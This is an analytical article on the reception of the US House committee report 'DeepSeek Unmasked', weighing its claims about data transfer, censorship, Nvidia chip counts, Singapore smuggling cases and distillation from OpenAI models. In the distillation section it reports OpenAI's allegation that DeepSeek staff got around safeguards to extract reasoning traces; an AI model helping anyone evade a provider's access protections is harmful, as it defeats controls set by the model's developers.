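# Reception and criticism of "DeepSeek Unmasked", the House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

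## What the report said and how it was received

The US House Select Committee on the CCP published "DeepSeek Unmasked", a report on the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek, on April 16, 2025. The Committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American AI models and running on restricted Nvidia chips. The report has eleven pages of text, followed by endnotes and a chart of the company's ownership.

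The Committee is bipartisan and examines America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In April 2025, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. High-Flyer Quant, a hedge fund he also founded, supplied DeepSeek with about $420 million and a supercomputer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before its final answer. DeepSeek said R1 beat some leading American systems on certain tests, and reports spread that it had cost less than $6 million to make. Technology shares fell because investors had assumed that AI of this quality required billions of dollars and enormous computing power. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry and also a good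 thing.

The price comes from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the general model on which the company built R1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*, the V3 paper put training costs at less than $5.6 million on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That sum covers only a final training run, not the work that led up to it.

Governments worried more about DeepSeek's app than its price. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea soon blocked the app or banned it from official devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts these restrictions in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

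Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers (with the reasoning traces, if available) and trains a second model to produce similar text. The second model acquires some of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The technique is proper in itself; the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of use forbid it, as OpenAI's do.

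R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The name "DeepSeek" therefore covers both an app and website that the company operates from China and a model that an American firm can run on its own machines without sending anything to China.

US export controls ban the sale of certain chips to China or require a licence for it. After the US announced sweeping controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed less powerful chips for the Chinese market. It sold the H800 there until the US restricted that chip in 2023. On April 15, 2025, the day before the report came out, the Trump administration told Nvidia it would now need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the full-strength H100, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese buyers.

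### The four findings

The Committee did not hold its findings with equal confidence, and the differences are easy to lose.

"DeepSeek Unmasked" stated without hedging that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Later in the report, the Committee conceded that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed". DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirms that user data goes to China, but it is unclear how much of it passes through China Mobile.

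The second finding, also stated without hedging, is that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents" to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The report hedges the supporting figure, saying "it has been reported" that the chatbot alters or suppresses 85% of its answers on topics the CCP considers sensitive.

On copying, the Committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used "unlawful model distillation techniques". It gave little support for the word "unlawful" in the body of the report, where it cited breaches of American companies' terms of service but named no statute. In one paragraph there, it also dropped the "highly likely" and stated as fact that DeepSeek staff hid behind aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

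The report hedges its chip finding twice. It says DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips, and that the company "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted" from export to China. Because of the word "currently", the description covers chips that DeepSeek bought lawfully before Washington restricted them, as well as smuggled ones.

The Committee made two recommendations based on these findings. The first was that Congress and the administration should expand and better enforce export controls and address the risks of Chinese AI models. This included more money for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, controls on the H20, rewards for whistleblowers, technology that reports a chip's location, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. The second was that Washington should "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise",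 which in practice means tracking Chinese progress towards highly advanced AI and drawing up contingency plans. On the same day, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia for details of its larger customers in eleven Asian countries. Nvidia replied publicly that it follows the government's export rules to the letter.

### Relay, and the loss of the hedges

Most news coverage relayed the report's findings. Bloomberg's story, published on April 16 as Bloomberg Law's *House Panel Calls DeepSeek a Risk, Presses Nvidia Over Sales* (2025), attributed the accusations to the lawmakers and included responses from the accused. Other outlets reprinted it. The law firm Mintz (2025) also summarised the report neutrally for its clients.

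Less careful retellings made the report's claims stronger, starting within the Committee. Its Democrats and Republicans issued separate press releases on the day of publication. The Democratic release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek "was likely trained" on material unlawfully obtained from American models. The Republican release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), made the claim without "likely". It also said that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses, a figure the Democratic release left out.

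That last change is serious because it turns a claim about 85% of the chatbot's answers on subjects like Tiananmen or Taiwan into a claim about 85% of all its answers, including those about recipes and homework. The broader claim spread, and Taipei Times (2025) told readers that up to 85% of responses on the chatbot are altered or suppressed. In Israel, Calcalist's *A profound threat* said the Committee had alleged "stolen model architecture", but the allegation concerned a model's outputs, not its design.

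The Committee's later statements also went further than the report. The April 25 issue of its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), said that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies, which the report does not mention. In January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary in a Committee letter (2026) that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and runs on restricted chips. He cited the 2025 report for both claims but left out its qualifiers. A follow-up Committee report in April 2026 said that "DeepSeek Unmasked" had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from copying and restricted chips. New evidence might have justified this firmer language, but citing the original report does not.

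### Critics and supporters

Some reporters assessed the report as well as summarizing it. Derek B. Johnson, in CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, credited the Committee with adding detail about the money and hardware behind R1, and thought it was now clear that DeepSeek "was far from a scrappy startup". But on distillation, chips and user data, he wrote that the report "endorses" claims that had been circulating for months. He also called OpenAI's complaint ironic, since OpenAI and other American companies face lawsuits alleging that they took protected work on a massive scale to train their own models.

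Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* was harsher on both counts. Its writer called the data finding "unsurprising" and had no sympathy for OpenAI, a company "infamous for taking content from across the web without permission". The charge of irony affects whether OpenAI deserves sympathy, but DeepSeek could have copied OpenAI's models however OpenAI trained them. Gizmodo also observed that OpenAI, a direct competitor with an interest in the outcome, helped to shape the finding, which is more relevant to whether the finding is reliable. The Committee quoted a long passage from OpenAI's letter and kept the document on file.

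Gizmodo also pointed out that R1 is free to download and that Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity were already hosting it. This limits the first finding to people who use DeepSeek's own app or website. It weakens the second finding, on censorship, less, because the Committee described both a filter that removes answers and a bias built into the model, and moving the model to an American server would not by itself remove the bias.

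Among think tanks, the clearest support came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security institute. In FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), Jack Burnham and Johanna Yang treated the report as part of a wider case against the company and wanted to go further, urging the administration to consider having the Defense Department review whether DeepSeek belongs on its list of Chinese military companies. They added other material, such as research by the risk firm Exiger on DeepSeek researchers' earlier ties to military-linked laboratories, but did not examine the Committee's evidence.

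The most sceptical treatment in a policy outlet is Huot-Marchand (2025), *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press. It sets the Committee's claims beside two expert views that predate the report, though readers could mistake them for responses to it. A CSIS report from March 2025 warned that it would be "a great mistake" to attribute DeepSeek's accomplishments to intellectual property theft and propaganda. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a different House panel on April 8, eight days before "DeepSeek Unmasked" was published, that American models also "ingest all of our data" and that the US should start with its own environment before claiming the moral high ground.

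Their view was common that spring. Witnesses at the April 8 hearing, including Gregory Allen of CSIS, cautioned against dismissing Chinese gains as mere imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). The Committee partly agreed. Its second recommendation described DeepSeek's emergence as a warning that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite American efforts to stop it. This is in tension with the report's opening paragraph, which speaks of stolen technology.

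Few analysts and AI researchers addressed the report by name, and those who did mostly used it as a source. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares R1 with an OpenAI model, cites the censorship finding as one reason for studying R1. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) testified to the Committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, exactly a year after the report's publication. He quoted the finding with its "highly likely" qualifier and said independent reporting had corroborated it. But the two news stories he cited date from January 2025, and their headlines concern OpenAI's own inquiry and a remark by a White House adviser. They reflect an earlier stage of the same suspicion, so they can't count as a check on the Committee's work.

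The method drew even less comment. In ironyman's *Deepseek Unmasked* thread on the forum Hacker News, one anonymous reader complained that the Committee disclosed little about how its investigation proceeded. Technical criticism focused mainly on the Committee's sources, and some of it predated the report.

### DeepSeek's silence and Beijing's replies

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg on April 16, and Huot-Marchand had received no response by May 1. In January 2026, Reuters asked DeepSeek about Moolenaar's letter for a story that The Standard carried as *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. DeepSeek again did not reply, though the request reached it outside Chinese business hours.

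On April 24, 2025, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) sent Liang a more formal request, with seven questions and a deadline of May 8. They asked what data DeepSeek trains on, where Americans' information goes, whether the company distilled American models, how it aligns its outputs with CCP ideology, and whether the Chinese state had ever requested its data. They did not cite "DeepSeek Unmasked", published eight days earlier, and relied on a January article in Fortune for the distillation claim. No reply from DeepSeek appears to be public, though it may have sent one privately.

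The Chinese government responded to the report once, briefly. An early version of Bloomberg's story, reprinted by Claims Journal, has no comment from the Chinese embassy in Washington. A later version, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Poses Profound Security Threat*, quotes embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu, who called the Committee's claims "groundless" and said that China has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. Liu's quoted remarks do not mention chips or distillation.

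They were also close to a stock formula. The day after the report came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson gave almost the same assurance when a reporter asked about Chinese drones photographing British infrastructure, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025* (2025) shows. Nobody asked about DeepSeek in that transcript or in the next day's, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 18, 2025* (2025).

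Several stronger Chinese statements concern other accusations, and quoting them as replies to the report would be a mistake:

- On June 26, 2025 a Defense Ministry spokesman objected to "slander and smear". He was answering a Reuters story about DeepSeek and the Chinese military, as reported by Jiang (2025), in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*.
- On October 9, 2025 the Foreign Ministry said there was nothing credible about the Committee. The subject, according to Xinhua's *US House committee slammed for attacking, smearing China* (2025), was an investigation into educational exchange.
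- In January 2026 Liu accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, in response to Moolenaar's letter about Nvidia.
- On April 10, 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the Committee's efforts to contain China near hysterical. CGTN's *Chinese Foreign Ministry* (2026) ties the remark to a tip line for reporting research cooperation.
- Later that April the embassy and the Foreign Ministry rejected a White House memo on distillation, the ministry calling its claims groundless, as told in AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

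DeepSeek's silence about the accusations is very weak evidence of guilt if the company would have kept quiet whether or not they were true. A Chinese company has reasons to ignore American legislators and reporters in either case. An honest answer about chips might expose suppliers, and an honest answer about censorship would mean discussing Chinese law in public. The report does not mention the Committee putting its findings to the company before publishing. DeepSeek did later answer questions from peer reviewers at the journal *Nature* about how it trained R1.

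DeepSeek knows which chips it owns, when it bought them and what accounts its staff opened with American AI companies. Because it has stayed silent, outsiders have had to rely on estimates and its competitors' claims instead of its records.

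## The estimate that DeepSeek has 60,000 Nvidia chips

The Committee took its estimate that DeepSeek has "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips" from one article, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published on January 31, 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out. The Committee broke the total down into 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

### What SemiAnalysis wrote

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000 Hopper GPUs", processors used to run AI models. They also wrote that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had invested in 10,000 A100s, GPUs from the generation before Hopper. These figures add up to the Committee's 60,000, but the Committee changed "around" to "at least", which turned an estimate that could be too high or too low into a minimum.

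In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had already told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia may not sell the H100 to Chinese buyers, so if Wang was right, nearly all of DeepSeek's chips would be contraband. Patel and colleagues warned against this reading and estimated that only about 10,000 of DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips were H100s. The Committee did not repeat Wang's claim, and it kept the H100s distinct by listing the four chip types separately.

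The Committee dropped other qualifications from the SemiAnalysis estimate. SemiAnalysis gave counts for the H800s and H100s but mentioned H20s only as orders ("many more"), so it is unclear how many had arrived. The Committee listed all 30,000 H20s as chips to which DeepSeek likely had "current access", then added thousands more on order. SemiAnalysis also wrote that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use some of them for trading. The Committee mentioned a shared A100 supercomputer in its pages on ownership, but attributed all 60,000 chips to DeepSeek in its section on chips.

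"DeepSeek Unmasked" also omits two of Patel and colleagues' points. These omissions matter most because the report's subtitle accuses the Chinese Communist Party of "Subverting U.S. Export Control Restrictions". According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before any restrictions existed. They also attributed DeepSeek's large stock of chips to "the lag in export controls", meaning that Washington was slow to restrict chips that Chinese firms were buying.

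The counts are hard to check. SemiAnalysis introduces them with "we believe" and refers readers who want detail to its Accelerator Model, a product it sells. The article offers some indirect support by reporting that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. That claim comes from the company, but it is weak evidence because it was meant to attract recruits.

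### Which chips were lawful to buy

The legal position differs for each of the four chips, and it depends on the date of purchase.

| Chip | Number in the estimate | What Nvidia reduced for China | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | Does owning it in China imply a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Nothing | Until 2022 | No, if High-Flyer bought in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Speed of data transfer between chips | From launch until late 2023 | Only if bought after the cut-off |
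| H20 | 30,000 | Computing power | From 2024 until April 2025 | No, if delivered by January 2025, when SemiAnalysis made its estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | Nothing | Never in practice, since Washington restricted it in 2022, the year it came out | Yes |

The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a handicap when thousands of them train one model together. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the US restricted exports of the H800 to China, has much less computing power than the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

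The Committee's claim that "tens of thousands" of these chips were "currently restricted from export" was accurate on April 16, 2025. The restrictions covered at least 30,000 of them, the A100s, H800s and H100s. Counting the H20s would bring the total to 60,000, since news of the H20 licence requirement had come out the day before. The Committee probably was not counting them, because its own recommendations ask Washington to add the H20 to the controls.

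The estimate is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, since it includes chips bought lawfully before the restrictions. Only the 10,000 H100s, a sixth of the total, imply a breach on their own. The number of chips obtained in breach of the rules could be higher if some A100s or H800s reached DeepSeek after their cut-off dates, but the Committee offered no evidence that they did. It also complained that American companies were supplying China with "the most advanced chips permissible" under the export rules. In criticizing the rules this way, the Committee conceded that many of the sales complied with them.

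In June 2025 Reuters explained, in a story NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, that importing advanced Nvidia chips into China without a licence broke US rules, but that Chinese companies could lawfully use the same chips remotely, in data centers in unrestricted countries. The exceptions were companies on a US trade blacklist, which did not include DeepSeek, and cases where the exporter knew that the chips were helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. SemiAnalysis wrote of "access" to chips that were "geographically distributed to an extent", so DeepSeek could have rented some of the H100s outside China. It can't have rented many if Patel and colleagues were right that it mostly runs its own data centers. The Committee recommended controls on remote access, so it knew that the rules had this gap.

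### The money and the training cluster

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. The commentator Glenn Luk objected that the totals in their table were faulty and that High-Flyer was too small a fund to have paid $1.6 billion, though he was criticizing SemiAnalysis rather than the Committee.

The first objection barely weakens the Committee's figure, because the four chip counts in the table add up to 60,000. An addition error elsewhere in the table would affect the costs more than the count.

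The objection about money is more serious. "DeepSeek Unmasked" reports $420 million of High-Flyer funding, about a quarter of the $1.6 billion. If the $1.6 billion covers all 60,000 chips, the average price with servers is about $27,000 a chip, and $420 million would buy roughly 16,000. The report gives the funding on page 2 and the chip count on page 7 but does not comment on the gap.

Later funding from High-Flyer could help explain the gap, since the Committee called the $420 million "initial". High-Flyer also bought the A100s two years before it founded DeepSeek, presumably from a different budget. But these explanations would have to cover more than a billion dollars, and nobody has produced accounts showing that they do. Elsewhere in the article, Patel and colleagues were more cautious, saying they were "confident" that spending exceeded $500 million. At $27,000 a chip, $500 million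 pays for fewer than 19,000. Luk's argument doesn't refute the estimate of 60,000, but it is a good reason to treat that number as in the upper part of a wide range, not as a minimum.

DeepSeek's own disclosure is much smaller: the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3. This does not contradict SemiAnalysis, because the 2,048 chips did one job and the 60,000 are everything that two companies are supposed to have. DeepSeek put the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours, a GPU hour being one chip running for one hour. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of work. At a rental price of $2 an hour it comes to $5.58 million, which is where the famous price comes from. (DeepSeek's later paper in *Nature* gave a much smaller sum for turning V3 into R1.)

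An AI company needs many other chips during such a training run. It uses them to test designs, most of which fail, to generate training data and to answer app users' questions. Patel and colleagues made this point about all large AI developers. So DeepSeek could have trained V3 exactly as it described whether it owned 15,000 chips or 60,000. The cluster it disclosed accounts for a fifth of the H800s in the estimate, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the rest.

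### The evidence from Singapore

The Committee's case that DeepSeek obtained chips illegally rests largely on Nvidia's sales to Singapore. The Committee's chart of Nvidia's sales by country shows China at 25% and Singapore at less than 5% in January 2022. After the export controls, the two shares swapped. Yet less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from chips physically shipped to Singapore, so the Committee questioned whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest of the chips sold there.

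Singapore and Nvidia had answered this question ten weeks earlier. *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, explained that many companies buy chips through a Singapore office for use in the US and other Western countries. It quoted Nvidia's regulatory filing, in which the company stated that most shipments associated with the Singapore revenue went elsewhere. Nvidia added that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reported that a minister, Tan See Leng, later told parliament that 22% of Nvidia's sales were billed in Singapore, but physical deliveries there came to less than 1% of revenue.

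The Committee mentioned none of this. It wrote that Nvidia's filings show Singapore as "the destination" for a significant share of sales, but the filings record where Nvidia sent the bill.

A gap between billing and shipment would appear whether customers centralized their accounts in Singapore or smugglers used Singapore companies as a front, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The official explanation doesn't rule out smuggling either. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter Tan described was about $35 billion, and 1% of that is $350 million, enough for some 13,000 chips at the average price implied by SemiAnalysis. The small share that did arrive in Singapore could, in principle, have supplied every H100 in the estimate.

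The Committee then made the much more specific claim that Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", in violation of US export controls. It cited a Reuters story, which Free Malaysia Today also published as *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025).

The story does not support the claim. Prosecutors charged the three men under Singapore's own law with defrauding server suppliers by lying about who would end up with the goods. Neither the police nor the charge sheets described the goods. The link to DeepSeek came from the broadcaster Channel News Asia, which said it "understood" the cases to be connected and named no source. Free Malaysia Today kept these qualifications, and the headline reproduced in the Committee's endnote attributes even the link to Nvidia chips to the media.

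Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, had given a fuller account on March 3, six weeks before the Committee published. According to his ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he could not put it more strongly. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he said there was some basis for assuming that they had left Malaysia but declined to speculate. The Committee must have known of the press conference, because it cited a Reuters report on it in the endnote just before the one for the charges.

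"DeepSeek Unmasked" also says that the arrests came "immediately after" the Select Committee's leaders wrote a letter about smuggling through Singapore. The letter was written in January, and the raids took place on February 26. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, Shanmugam said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that the United States had made no request.

The case has since grown. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes false statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, and a house worth about S$55 million that one defendant allegedly bought partly with the proceeds. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a fifth person in November 2026 over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight,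 a common arrangement for AI work. The suspicion of a large trade in servers with false paperwork has therefore held up well, but the Committee's statement that the chips went to DeepSeek has less support, because the police have not named DeepSeek as the destination.

### Later evidence

The strongest support for the H100 part of the estimate came two months after the report. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. Three other people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Their account is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000, but also with a much smaller number, such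 as 1,000. Reuters could not verify a number, according to NDTV's version of the story.

Nvidia disagreed. Its spokesman said a company review indicated that DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia knows its direct customers but knows less about where servers go after they are resold, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia and the three sources could also both be right, if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and kept H100s for other work.

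The Committee later obtained documents from Nvidia, and its letter of January 28, 2026 quotes them to show that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. The documents are the best documentary evidence so far that the two companies worked together, and they are consistent with DeepSeek's account of its hardware. But the letter gives no count of DeepSeek's chips and does not mention H100s. Its only hard number is from a line in Nvidia's internal reporting, that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 paper, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them, and the line can't serve as an independent check on DeepSeek's claim.

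Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer, and Moolenaar accepted that nothing public at the time suggested otherwise. In its reply, which The Standard carried, Nvidia said that China's military has more than enough domestic chips and that depending on American ones would make no sense. The reply responds to the letter's military argument but does not address the question of DeepSeek's chips.

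By then the accusation concerned Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to ship to China. When reports of smuggled Blackwells appeared in December 2025, Nvidia called the idea far-fetched but said it follows up every tip, according to ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that two months later a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and Nvidia declined to comment.

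The same official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. This makes the claim hard to test, because a model with no traces could have been built with or without Blackwell chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. These signs don't necessarily mean that the chips were smuggled into China. According to Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026), US officials worried that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy them through overseas subsidiaries.

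If the Blackwell claim is true, it makes the Committee's general suspicion of DeepSeek more plausible. But it does not support the estimate of 60,000 chips, which includes no Blackwells and describes the company a year earlier.

DeepSeek is meanwhile turning to Chinese suppliers. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

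The nearest thing to a count from DeepSeek is a remark that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly made in July 2026. *DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Serbian press, quotes him as saying that the company had computing power equal to only 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If that is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s that spring. SemiAnalysis treats the H800 as equal to the H100 in computing power, so its estimate for January 2025 comes to the equivalent of 20,000 H100s even without the A100s and H20s. Liang may have left out High-Flyer's machines or older chips, and he would have good reason not to mention any that he wasn't supposed to own. But unless he left out a great deal, the estimate that the Committee presented as a minimum was more than double the actual figure.

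## The accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

The Committee's case that DeepSeek copied American AI models depends mainly on one paragraph from a letter OpenAI sent it. People call all the claims in that paragraph "distillation", but the claims describe different practices and need different evidence.

### What "distillation" can mean

Researchers introduced the term "distillation" in 2015 for a method in which one model learns to match another model's probabilities for each possible output. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is impossible with models that customers access over the internet, because their owners don't reveal the necessary information. In the dispute over DeepSeek, the word has referred to four looser practices.

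| Practice | What the developer does | OpenAI's claim in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing AI-written text | Trains on web pages, some of which contain chatbot answers that people have posted | None |
| Training on answers | Collects another model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones | DeepSeek "likely" did this with open-source models |
| Training on reasoning traces | Does the same with another model's step-by-step working | DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs" |
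| Grading and filtering | Has another model score its own model's answers, or sort and rewrite its training data | DeepSeek employees did this with OpenAI's models |

OpenAI also wrote that R1's "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" resemble those of its own models. Such a resemblance could come from training on web text, on the OpenAI models' answers or on their reasoning traces.

In the quoted paragraph, OpenAI did not directly accuse DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which is what most people would take copying to mean. Its closest claim was that DeepSeek used OpenAI models to "transform" training data, since a model trained on rewritten text learns partly from the output of the model that rewrote it.

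Published definitions of distillation differ. The Committee defined it as the extraction of another model's reasoning capabilities, which suggests it meant reasoning traces. In a February 2026 Reuters story, Seetharaman and Arámburo defined it as having an older model judge the quality of a newer one's answers. A reader who knew only the Reuters definition would think the accusation against DeepSeek was much milder than the Committee intended.

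### How much OpenAI's testimony proves

OpenAI can see what an account asked its models and what they returned, but not what DeepSeek did with the outputs afterwards. The company wrote that DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning outputs which "can be used in" distillation, but it did not say that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The Committee went further and judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation to make "an imitation AI model".

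The claim about grading requires less inference. The purpose of a request to score a batch of answers or clean up a training set is clear from the request itself, so OpenAI could establish the claim from its logs alone.

But OpenAI did not publish the logs, and the Committee reproduced none of them, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees or how many requests the accounts made. The quoted paragraph also gives no dates, which is a serious gap because anything DeepSeek extracted after January 2025 could not have helped it build R1.

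The Committee wrote that "U.S. industry leaders" had "high confidence" that the copying took place. It named only OpenAI, and did not say how many others there were or whether they had their own evidence. If the others relied only on OpenAI's account, their confidence is not additional evidence of copying.

OpenAI also told the Committee that DeepSeek, rather than an American lab, was the first company to match its reasoning models. The timing suggests copying, but DeepSeek could also have been first because it was good at reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers).

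OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in the outcome, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, and its claims were specific enough that it would be embarrassed if its logs later proved them wrong. Its letter is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's models in ways it forbids, but much weaker evidence that R1's abilities come from those models.

### Whether the copying was "unlawful"

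The Committee titled its discussion of copying "DeepSeek's Potential Unauthorized Distillation of U.S. AI Models", which is more careful wording than "unlawful". The only rule the Committee quoted there is the clause in OpenAI's terms of use against using OpenAI's output to develop competing models.

Breaking that clause is a breach of contract, for which OpenAI could close the account or sue, but it is not by itself a crime or a theft. The finding also uses the word "stealing", which is even harder to support because the same terms of use give customers ownership of the output they receive. The clause does cover grading, since a score is also output. It would not cover text that other OpenAI customers had generated and DeepSeek gathered from the public web.

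The Committee also wrote that DeepSeek personnel "fraudulently evaded" protective measures. The best argument for the word "unlawful" is that gaining access by deception could break fraud or computer-misuse laws. The Committee did not make that argument, and it mentioned no lawsuit or prosecution.

Other accounts have also confused violating a company's terms with breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had accused three Chinese labs of violating "corporate law", but in the statement Fortune quoted, Anthropic alleged only violations of its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Lambert recalls that American academics worried about identical terms in 2022 and 2023, when they too were training models on the outputs of commercial ones. The worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against any of the smaller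 developers.

### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), and released the company's exchanges with the reviewers. The paper's supplement contains the fullest technical account.

DeepSeek admitted to absorbing AI-written text. It trained the base version of V3 on web pages and e-books, and it had noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek said it did not intentionally add OpenAI's output in the last phase of this training. (Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* carries the same passage, but it is quoting DeepSeek and did not verify the statement.)

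DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. The denial is most persuasive for R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, giving it problems with known answers and rewarding correct answers. This process has no step that would use another model's worked solutions.

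R1's training had more steps. DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero solve them, kept the correct and readable solutions, and used V3 and human annotators to edit them. It trained the base model on these examples before reinforcement learning, and later trained it on about 800,000 more, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1. If this account is complete, R1's traces derive from R1-Zero. But DeepSeek released only a sample of the data, so nobody can confirm this. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher who published a critical review of the study objects that the study's main text covers the training data in one sentence.

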